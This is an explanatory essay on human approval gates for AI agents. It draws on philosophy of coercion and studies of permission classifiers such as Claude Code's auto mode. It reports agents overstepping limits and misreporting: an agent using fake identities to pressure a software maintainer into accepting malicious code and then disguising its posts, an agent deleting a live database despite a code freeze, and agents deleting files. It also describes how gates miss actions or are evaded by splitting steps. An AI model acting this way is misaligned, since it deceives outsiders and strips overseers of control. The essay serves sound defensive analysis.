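A mistaken deletion can ruin a company without putting pressure on anybody. Coercion is a separate problem, and philosophers disagree about how to define it. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set the terms of the modern debate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises it, one party coerces another if and only if six conditions hold:

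1. The coercer aims to keep the other party from doing something.
2. The coercer communicates a claim to the other party.
3. According to the claim, the coercer will answer that act with a consequence that makes it less attractive than not acting.
4. The other party finds the claim credible.
5. The other party doesn't do the act.
6. Part of the reason is to make the consequence less likely.

When the purchasing agent demands parts, the act it wants to prevent is the supplier's failure to deliver them.

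This definition needs two changes before a gate can use it. A threat that fails isn't coercion under the fifth condition, so nobody could classify the agent's message until the supplier had responded, but a gate has to classify it before it is sent. Several philosophers call a successful attempt "coercion" and use "coerciveness" for a quality of the attempt itself, which a gate can assess.

The definition also leaves out direct force. If the agent cut the supplier's access without saying anything and restored it once the parts came, it would have made no threat. Michael Bayles and Grant Lamond count force as coercion too, and Scott Anderson points out that people often combine force with threats, as when police officers give a prisoner orders and also shackle him. A company has as much reason to control an agent's use of force as its use of threats.

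For an approval gate, an action is coercive if a reasonable counterpart would read it as an attempt to change their behaviour by making them worse off or threatening to. The agent's private purpose is not the test, because the counterpart responds to how they interpret the action. The American signals did not reassure the captain of B-59 for the same reason.

### Threats, offers and warnings

Threats and offers have the same form. In both, one party says it will do something if the other acts in a certain way, and not otherwise. In the encyclopedia's example, either a robber or a drug company could propose "your money or your life".

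Philosophers distinguish threats from offers by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is how things would stand without the proposal. A robber makes a threat because a victim who refuses gets hurt, and people who keep their wallets normally don't. Refusing a travel agent only leaves the customer without a holiday, as they would normally have been anyway, so the travel agent has made an offer.

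A warning describes a consequence that the speaker doesn't control or would bring about anyway. "If the parts aren't here by Friday, our line will stop" is a warning. "If they aren't here by Friday, we won't pay your other invoices" is a threat, because the manufacturer is free to pay them.

Some messages could be either a warning or a threat. "We will have to buy elsewhere" is a warning if the manufacturer needs the parts and would buy them elsewhere anyway, but a threat if it would switch only to punish the supplier. Lamond's account of coercion offers a useful test, since he argues that the distinctive wrong of such threats is proposing to do something because the recipient doesn't want it. A purchasing agent could also write that "our system suspends late suppliers automatically". The manufacturer wrote that rule and can switch it off, even though the message sounds like a warning about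 a machine.

### Worse off than what?

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean either what people predict or what they have a right to. In his best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every day and then proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. Compared with what the slave predicts, this is an offer, since refusing would leave the slave no worse off than usual. But the slave has a right not to be beaten at all, and by that standard the proposal is a threat.

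A milder version happens in business. Suppose the manufacturer always pays its supplier 60 days late, and its agent proposes to pay on time in return for a 2% discount. The supplier would be better off than it has learned to expect, but the contract already entitles it to payment on time. Relative to the contract, the manufacturer is threatening to keep paying late unless it gets the discount.

When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr goes further and lets the recipient's preferences decide in every case. But workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view a boss who proposes to fire a shirker is making a coercive threat. So is a utility that proposes to cut off a customer who won't pay, since customers would prefer free electricity. Using past experience alone as the baseline also gives the wrong result in ordinary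 trade. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Harry Frankfurt's reply to Nozick, gives the case of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, also called *Coercion*, offers the most influential alternative. For Wertheimer, a proposal is a threat if the recipient would be worse off than it ought to be, which usually means the proposer would violate its rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. The test gives sensible answers for shirkers and unpaid bills, and it suits a court, which hears both sides and establishes the facts before applying it.

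An agent in the middle of a dispute is in a much worse position. Suppose the contract allows the manufacturer to withhold payments from a supplier in default. Withholding a payment leaves the supplier no worse off than it is entitled to be if the parts are missing, but violates its rights if they are in the second warehouse. The purchasing agent believes the parts are missing, so it would apply Wertheimer's test and conclude that it isn't threatening anyone. The supplier's agent, with a delivery receipt on file, would conclude the opposite. If the purchasing agent is wrong, the same mistake that led it to withhold payment would also keep the gate from stopping it.

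A gate should therefore use a broader test and stop any proposal or action that would leave the supplier worse off than it is used to being, or worse off than it would be entitled to be if its own account of the facts were true. This covers both the withheld payment and the offer to pay on time for a discount. It will also produce false alarms, for example when the agent asks for a lower price on the next order and says it will otherwise buy less. The manager can then telephone the warehouse and apply Wertheimer's test herself. Wertheimer would probably not object to this division of labour, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

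Whether a message is coercive depends on the parties' relative power as well as its wording. Joan McGregor argues that coercion in a market means using superior bargaining power. On her account, the weaker party must depend on the stronger one, and the stronger one must have influence over whether the weaker one suffers some serious harm. A supplier that sells 5% of its output to the manufacturer can ignore a stern email, but one that sells 80% may read the same email as an order. The agent's software can look up that percentage more easily than it can judge the tone of a message.

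### Deterring and compelling

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, distinguished two uses of threats in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A deterrent threat is meant to keep an opponent from doing something, so the threatener announces the consequence and then waits, acting only if the opponent moves. A compelling threat is meant to make the opponent do something, and the threatener often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the opponent complies.

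A clause that deducts 2% for each week of delay deters late deliveries. The manager agreed to the clause when she signed the contract, and the supplier knew about it before shipping anything. By contrast, withholding an earlier payment until the parts arrive is an attempt to compel the supplier. It begins with a new hostile step, and the supplier can end it only by visibly giving way.

Compelling someone also requires a deadline they can meet. Claude 3.5 Haiku's one-second ultimatum in Vending-Bench was absurd partly because no supplier could have complied with it. In the late-delivery case, no deadline would be long enough, because the supplier has already delivered the parts and can't satisfy the demand under any amount of pressure. The agent should treat continued refusal as a reason to doubt its facts, but it will press harder if it reads the refusal as stubbornness.

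### The late delivery again

The table applies both ideas to four steps the purchasing agent might take and to the accidental loss of the two firms' shared drawings.

| Step | Does it press the supplier? | Is it hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | No | No |
| Lawful notice of legal action | Yes | Partly, once the supplier has called its lawyers |
| Withheld payment | Yes | The money is easy to release, but credit and trust may not return |
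| Threat to end the contract | Yes | The words are easy to withdraw, but the commitment isn't |
| Mistaken deletion of the only copy of the drawings | No | Yes |

An agent can freely send a supplier a reminder, because a reminder attaches no consequence to the supplier's choice. Adding "or we will review our relationship" makes the reminder a veiled threat.

The notice of legal action is the hardest to classify. If the manufacturer has a good claim, it has a right to sue, so Wertheimer would not call the notice a threat. Mitchell Berman similarly holds that a threat is wrong only if carrying it out would be wrong. Blackmail is a difficult case for that view, because a blackmailer may threaten to reveal something he has a right to reveal. Whatever the notice's moral status, the manager has a practical reason to see it before the agent sends it. Once lawyers are involved, the two firms' staff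 may stop speaking frankly to each other and may never make the telephone call that would have located the parts.

The threat to end the contract shows most clearly why a test of irreversibility isn't enough. Sending it changes no file and moves no money, and the agent could retract it a minute later. But if the supplier ignores it, the manager must either end a contract she wanted to keep or back down, after which the supplier has less reason to believe her next threat. Schelling observed that people make threats believable by giving themselves something to lose if they don't follow through. The purchasing agent would be staking the manager's reputation in this way without her knowledge. Benjamin Sachs argues that making a threat tends to make the threatener more likely to carry it out, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as "self-incitement".

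A retraction can also fail legally. Under US law on the sale of goods, a party that has clearly announced it won't perform can usually retract that only until the other side cancels or changes its plans in reliance on the announcement. If the purchasing agent wrongly announced that the manufacturer would accept no more parts, the supplier might be free to cancel before the manager had read the message.

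Deleting the drawings is the reverse case, an action that was irreversible but not coercive. The agent may have made an honest mistake about which folder was out of date, and it was not trying to get anything from the supplier. A gate that checked only for threats and pressure would allow this deletion.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

The most serious unauthorised action that AISI found on the live internet involved pressuring a real person. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but a human maintainer has to approve them. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code.

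When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it also claimed to have corrected an accidental mistake while swapping in a new version of the malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

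Nobody had asked the agent to pressure or deceive anyone. It was trying to solve the exercise, and AISI had given it open internet access with the usual filters switched off. AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that instruction clearly necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. But AISI reports that these prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

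It is unclear how well the agent understood what it was doing. In reasoning that iTnews quotes, it judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real, but it seems to have thought the developers were part of the exercise. AISI calls the evidence mixed and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Whether this was coercion depends on the definition. John Stuart Mill wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion", and several invented people urging a maintainer to say yes imitate public opinion. Nozick's conditions aren't met, because AISI describes no threatened consequence and the maintainer didn't give in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also excludes emotional manipulation from the narrower sense of the word. "Attempted manipulation" is probably more accurate. But a principal would want to stop it at least as much as an open threat, since the target of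 an open threat knows who is making it. Approval gates should therefore cover pressure that works by deception.

A test for irreversibility would have missed most of what the agent did. It could have closed an account or deleted a comment at any time, and many agents have good reasons to open accounts and post comments. The harm would have come later, when other people installed the approved code on their own machines. Even after the attempt failed, AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users the agent had contacted.

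## Turning the classes into rules an agent can apply

A manager can tell her agent that coercive and irreversible steps need her approval, but the software around the agent then has to decide whether a particular command or email is such a step. It can check the action against a list, test what the action would do, rely on the agent to recognise such steps, or pass the action to a separate classifier, usually a second model. Many products combine these methods.

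### Lists of tools and commands

People can list beforehand which kinds of action need approval, so that the software only has to match each proposed action to an entry. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself, carries out medium-risk actions with the operator aware of them, and waits for explicit human approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, so enforcement doesn't depend on how the agent interprets "high-risk".

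AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility. A threat to a supplier might score low on both, so the purchasing manager would have to add coercion as a third criterion. She would also need tools narrow enough to classify. "End contract" is easy to classify, but "send email" could send either a reminder or an ultimatum. She could split it into one tool that sends a fixed reminder without approval and another that requires approval to send free text.

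Withholding a payment is harder to list because the agent does it by doing nothing, so the gateway has no command to block. The manufacturer can fix this by having its accounting system pay every invoice on the due date unless someone places a hold. Placing a hold is an action, so the list can include it.

Lists work worst for coding agents because their most important tool, the shell, is a command line that can run almost any program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is close to allowing everything.

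### Testing the consequences

The same command can also do different things in different places, so no list of commands can distinguish its harmless uses from its harmful ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. A separate file in the project determines what it deletes, and in one of their two workspaces it removes the source code and its history.

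Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container with the network switched off. It records what the command read, changed and tried to send, then gives a short report to a second model. That model compares these effects with the user's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

To test it, Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a matching version in which the tool was harmless.

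| What the second model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that a model had predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that Caper had observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them, but with predictions, the second model's confidence was too low for it to let the harmless tools run.

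This matters for hostile steps because nobody can try them out first. Caper can undo changes only inside its own container, but the main consequence of a threat is how the supplier responds. A gate on threats therefore has to rely on prediction, and it will probably stop many messages that would have done no harm. The manager can accept this if the agent seldom proposes a threat.

### Relying on the agent to stop

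*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works in a web browser alongside its user. In one example, an employee asks it to book a shuttle to work. The agent finds the shuttle, then asks him to enter his payment details and approve the booking.

The system also has to decide when to interrupt the user. Mozannar and colleagues leave this to the lead agent, guided by a short description in plain language. The description allows questions and requests for help only after the other agents have failed at a step. They chose the wording through informal testing because they had no data on when an interruption is right.

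*AgentAbstain* tests whether agents stop when they should. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should refuse or ask about, for example because a detail is missing or two records conflict. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. A policy that acts at random can't score above 25%.

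The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should. Some agents stopped too late. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that they couldn't complete the request. The equivalent mistake in the late-delivery case would be to end the contract before asking the manager whether the delay was serious.

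Half of the benchmark's pairs involve only requests for information, so it covers more than dangerous actions. Developers have also released stronger models since. But skill and restraint are only weakly linked, so the newer models may not have solved the problem.

Training can improve an agent's restraint, at least on familiar kinds of task. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) rewarded a small model for finishing tasks with no more authority than they required. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs in which it exceeded that authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. On an outside benchmark, where a limited tool fails temporarily and the agent may switch to a more powerful one, the rate barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. It fell to 38% after further training on tasks in the style of that benchmark. Tu and Tu conclude that such training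 complements permission gates but can't replace them.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic released as a research preview in March 2026, leaves the decision to a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks, which some developers did because the default settings required their approval for every file change and command.

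The software sorts each action into one of three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has allowed in advance, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately. Anthropic's reason is that users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
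3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and messages to outside services.

Anthropic instructs the classifier's quick first check to err towards blocking, and the slower second check receives the same information. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

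At launch, the classifier had more than twenty default rules for blocking, in four groups:

- **Destroying or leaking data**, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal files outside.
- **Weakening security**, such as switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- **Trusting things without good reason**, such as running code from an outside source or searching for usable passwords.
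- **Bypassing review or affecting other people**, such as changing a live service or a shared job that the agent didn't create.

The classifier checks an action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then determines whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised.

The first group covers many irreversible actions, and the last protects colleagues who share a system, but none covers threats or commercial pressure. A company can add its own groups, and the manufacturer would need one for steps against suppliers.

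The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its actions, because that text could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the results that tools return, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on its test of overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

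Without the missing information, if an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the ID up or invented it. The classifier also depends heavily on what appears to come from the user. When *Ajar* (2026) put an instruction to make a particular call into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call tried.

A human approver needs information the classifier doesn't get, including the stock record and the delivery date. But a persuasive summary could sway the purchasing manager too, so the request should show her the records themselves before the agent's conclusions.

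### Why one test found 17% misses and another 81%

Anthropic measured the classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 real overeager actions, or 17%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had consented to.

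Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran an outside test in April 2026 and found far more misses. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files, and varied how clearly each named its target. For every request, they decided in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to touch. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then made 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something the user had not authorised it to touch.

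| Route | Unauthorised changes | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions that the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's figure comes from actions that never reached the classifier, which made up 36.8% of all changes, authorised or not. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing an item, it edited the file directly, and auto mode treated this as routine editing. A company that keeps live settings or stock records in such files has the same gap, but one that keeps them elsewhere may not.

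The 70.3% reflects harder cases. In each of Anthropic's 52 examples, a person had already found the action objectionable, because an employee had refused it or someone had flagged it later. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, with names that differed by a few characters. The classifier would have needed the list of jobs to see that a job belonged to a colleague, but Anthropic removes tool results, including that list.

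The classifier seemed to react more to how drastic an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. When requests concerned high-impact systems, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

These results come from one model, one run of each request and simulated commands. A second model judged the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests used such different tasks. Neither figure is a forecast for the purchasing agent, but if it often has to choose between similar order numbers on vague instructions, its manager should expect something worse than 17%.

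### Later results

Auto mode has changed since April. Anthropic made it the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, citing tests in which it blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than human reviewers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary overreach, so the 7% does not replace the 17% miss rate for ordinary overreach.

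Some of the changes make auto mode judge actions more by their consequences. The classifier now receives information about any unsaved work before a command that could discard it. Before the agent uploads code, it checks whether the destination is public. Anthropic has also created a class of actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier is designed never to approve. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

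In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published a comparison of all four methods. The first column of results comes from SABER, a set of 682 programming tasks in which the obvious approach causes harm, and the second comes from their own tasks with hidden damage.

| What decides | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, hidden damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% |
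| The agent, after seeing what it changed | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Auto mode's classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The agent did fairly well at repairing damaged files once it saw the damage. On SABER it did no better than with no gate, partly because it couldn't take back a password it had already sent.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with other developers' models as both the agent and the classifier, so the auto mode figures don't measure Anthropic's product as sold. They also designed the hidden-damage tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. A fairer comparison kept the models and the Claude Code software the same and replaced the classifier with Caper. With Caper, 10.0% of SABER tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with auto mode's classifier. On the hidden-damage tasks, the figures were 6.9% and 62.7%.

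### Small steps that add up

All of these methods mainly judge one action at a time, but a supplier responds to everything that has happened to it. Suppose the purchasing manager, tired of approving trivial disputes, lets the agent hold back up to $1,000 on an invoice and cut an order by up to 10% without asking. The agent still believes that Monday's delivery never came, and each morning it takes another of these mild steps.

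| Day | What the agent does | The supplier's position |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Holds back $900 on one invoice | $900 unpaid |
| Friday | Holds back $900 on each of four more | $4,500 unpaid |
| Monday | Cuts the next order by 10% | $4,500 unpaid, order down 10% |
| Tuesday | Cuts the same order by another 10% | $4,500 unpaid, order down 19% |
| Wednesday | Cuts it by 10% twice more | $4,500 unpaid, order down 34% |

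Every step is within the rules, but by Wednesday a reasonable supplier would conclude that its customer was in financial trouble or about to leave, and would stop giving it credit. The manager would have refused if the agent had proposed withholding $4,500 and cutting the order by a third together.

Existing safeguards catch only some such series. Auto mode's classifier treats several commands joined on one line as a single action, and it receives the agent's earlier calls in the transcript. But if the purchasing agent starts a new session every morning, Monday's cut may be missing from Tuesday's transcript. The rule that stops an agent after three or 20 blocks doesn't help either, because nothing in this series gets blocked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could split a harmful change into commands that each look benign, but neither of their benchmarks tests this. Tu and Tu's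 measure of excess authority records only the highest level an agent reaches on each kind of risk, so ten small oversteps score the same as one.

A cumulative limit compares the supplier's current position with its starting position. The manager could require approval once the agent is holding more than $2,000 of a supplier's money, or once an order is more than 15% below the agreed quantity. The software would then have stopped the third deduction, on Friday, and the second cut, on Tuesday.

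Some steps, such as a late forecast or a curt email, have no obvious monetary value. The manager could limit the number of these steps instead, but a fixed limit suits some suppliers badly. Suppose a large supplier sends 400 invoices a month and 1% contain genuine errors, each of which justifies a small deduction. If the agent needs approval after three deductions, it will have to ask in about 57% of months even though every deduction is justified. Raising the limit to eight reduces this to about 2% of months, but in a real misunderstanding the agent could then take eight unfavourable steps before anyone looked. It seems better to limit money and quantities where possible, and to limit the number of other steps according to how much business the two firms do.

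The time period involves a similar choice. A limit that resets every week would have let the agent start again on Monday, while one that never resets would eventually make it ask about everything. The count also has to cover all of the company's agents, because otherwise the purchasing agent and a finance agent could each stay within its own limit while the supplier felt the effect of both.

When the limit triggers, the approval request should show the whole series. A request to hold back $900 looks trivial, and the manager might approve it without knowing about the two earlier ones. Because the limit is based on the effect on the supplier, it also works if an agent deliberately splits up a step to get past a gate.

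### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

A manager can write any of these rules into the agent's instructions in a few minutes, without changing any software, but the agent may not follow it. Jason Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the code, when Replit's agent deleted his live database in July 2025. According to @IT, a Japanese technology news site, he had told the agent 11 times in plain language not to make changes. The agent concluded that recreating the database tables was the cleanest fix, and it destroyed more than 1,200 records.

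Lemkin's instructions left the agent nothing to infer. But a rule in a prompt is only one influence on what the model does, alongside the task itself, and repeating the rule doesn't block the forbidden action. In a long session, the software may also shorten or summarise older messages to fit the model's limits, and the rule can be lost.

Written rules can also conflict. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a one-page rules file. One rule required a particular safeguard against duplicate requests, and another told the agents to do exactly what the task asked. The task didn't ask for the safeguard. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, Codex CLI, added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

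Dhuri also placed a software gate between three of the agents and a simulated service. In 5 of 90 gated runs, an agent tried something forbidden, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, agents with the rules file were never run without the gate, so the experiment can't show how much the written rules helped. The numbers are also small, and all five blocked attempts came from one agent. But the gate worked whether or not an agent had read the rules.

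A software gate protects only the routes it covers. Auto mode's classifier did not check the file edits in the test by Ji and colleagues, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's data sent its command directly to the hosting company. Building the gate into the system it protects is therefore safer. If the manufacturer's accounting system rejects any payment hold without the manager's sign-off, the gate applies whichever tool the agent uses to request the hold.

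The agent must also be unable to change the gate. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a settings file inside a project cannot turn on auto mode or switch off permission checks. Without this restriction, an agent allowed to edit project files freely might weaken its own gate.

Written rules still reduce what the gate has to stop. In one of Dhuri's tests, an agent found an access token in the project. Without the rules file, it used the token on the service in all five runs. With the file, it tried to use a token only once, and the gate blocked it. If that pattern holds in larger tests, a manager who writes her rules down and also enforces them in software will have fewer requests to read.

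## What counts as explicit approval

The manufacturer's accounting system can wait for the purchasing manager to agree before stopping a payment, but it still has to recognise her agreement. She might click a button under a full description of the step, answer a long email with "fine, deal with it", or have agreed to something similar last month. If the system decides which of these counts as approval, it is again guessing what she wants, which the gate was meant to prevent.

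### Five conditions

An approval should release a gated action only if it meets all five conditions in the table. Each example comes from the late delivery and lacks only the condition it illustrates.

| Condition | Example in which it alone is missing |
|---|---|
| The approver has the authority | The warehouse supervisor agrees to withhold a payment, but only the manager may decide that |
| The approval names this action and this target | The manager approves withholding payment on invoice 118, and the agent withholds it on invoice 181 |
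| It rests on accurate information | The request states that the agent checked both warehouses, but it checked only one |
| It is still current | The manager agrees on Thursday, the clerk books in the parts on Friday morning, and the agent withholds the payment on Friday afternoon |
| It covers the likely consequences | Everything in the request is true, but it leaves out that this supplier stops all shipments to customers who miss a payment |

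The supervisor may know more about the missing parts than the manager does, so his answer is useful evidence. But he can't commit the firm to a dispute. An automatic reply carries no authority, although GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated one as approval in AISI's tests.

Mismatched and outdated approvals occur in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent then did, even though nothing had changed since it was given. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

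A request meets the accuracy condition if it correctly reports what the agent checked, what it found and what it left unchecked. If every fact also had to turn out to be true, nobody would know whether an approval was valid until the dispute was over. If the agent did check both warehouses but a clerk had mislaid the delivery note, the manager's approval was valid, even though it was a mistake. Commands are harder to report correctly, as the "make clean" example from Wu and colleagues showed.

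An approver can also know exactly what the agent will do without knowing what the consequences will be. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol that got a file path wrong and ran a deletion command on its user's home directory. A gate could have required approval for the exact command, but the command alone wouldn't have shown which files would be deleted or whether the user accepted losing them.

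The consequences may also depend on earlier steps, as with the daily $900 deductions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that the approval screen show the combined effect of the pending step and the earlier ones, measured against the user's original policy. The paper acknowledges that this proposal has risks. An approver who reads only the summary will miss whatever it leaves out.

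### How the guess comes back

In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something in the conversation as approval without checking whether it covered the damage the action could do.

Some of the misread words were general requests. One user had written "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code). The agent force-pushed, overwriting the code's recorded history. Force-pushing is one way to tidy a pull request, but the user hadn't named it and may not have expected it. Similarly, "sort out the late order" might lead the purchasing agent to withhold a payment.

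An earlier approval can also mislead. Anthropic found misses in which the user had approved a similar action before, and it concludes that one approval doesn't establish a pattern. A manager who once agreed to withhold payment from a bankrupt supplier has not agreed to withhold it from a supplier that is three days late.

Silence is weak evidence of approval. A manager who doesn't reply may be asleep, may have read the message and disagreed, or may never have received it. An agent that writes "I will withhold payment at noon unless you object" has replaced the approval gate with a notice, because it will act even if the manager never replies.

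Anthropic already instructs its classifier against such readings, for example by telling it to treat "can we fix this?" as a question and not an order. Anthropic tried to reduce the remaining misses by rewording the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is understandable for a coding tool, where requiring users to name every command would block a lot of work they had plainly asked for. The purchasing manager can set a more literal standard, because her agent should propose withholding a payment only a few times a month.

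Users can also grant far more than they mean to. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of "read the file and follow its instructions", which passes the user's authority to whoever wrote the file. Similarly, a user who says "do whatever the contract allows" may unintentionally authorize termination if the contract allows it.

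An agent may even lose the instruction to ask for approval. In another case from *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence group. She blamed the agent's summary of its conversation history, which had left out her instruction to wait for approval.

All of these failures become less likely if approval exists only as a record in the surrounding software. The manager answers a specific request on a designated screen, the software stores her answer, and the agent can't create that record itself. Her emails can still guide what the agent proposes, but they can't authorize a gated action. She will sometimes have to click a button after writing "yes, withhold it", but this is a minor annoyance when the action could start a dispute.

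### When only the authorisation changes

Some approvers are programs, often called guardrails, that review each proposed action. A good guardrail's decision should change when the permission changes, even if the action stays the same. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* with 50 scenarios. Each scenario kept one operation fixed, including the amount and the recipient, and placed it in four contexts, two that permitted it and two that forbade it. For instance, a refund is permitted while the employee behind it holds an active delegation and forbidden once the firm withdraws the delegation. Three security specialists independently labelled all 200 cases, and all three agreed on 186.

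The main test used 40 of the scenarios, with 80 permitted and 80 forbidden cases, so a guardrail that always allowed or always blocked would get half the cases wrong.

| Guardrail | Permitted cases allowed (of 80) | Forbidden cases allowed (of 80) | No usable answer (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 | 6 | 0 |
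| NeMo self-check | 72 | 14 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 69 | 17 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 46 | 47 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 76 | 58 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 72 | 0 |

Two of the eight followed the authorisation perfectly, while PolicyGuard allowed forbidden operations about as often as permitted ones. Qwen3Guard detects harmful content and has no setting for permissions, so Jing and colleagues included it only as a comparison. Qwen3Guard's result shows why a firm shouldn't use a content filter to approve actions, since the wording of a payment stop is equally inoffensive whether or not the manager has agreed to it.

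A guardrail can also look strict because it is malfunctioning. In a further test, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to give its reasons in a structured format. The model let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them were stopped only because the software couldn't read its answer. It also allowed just 10 of the 80 permitted operations. Once the software forced the output into a valid format, the model allowed 71 permitted operations and still no forbidden ones. Counting only the forbidden operations blocked would therefore have shown no difference between the two versions.

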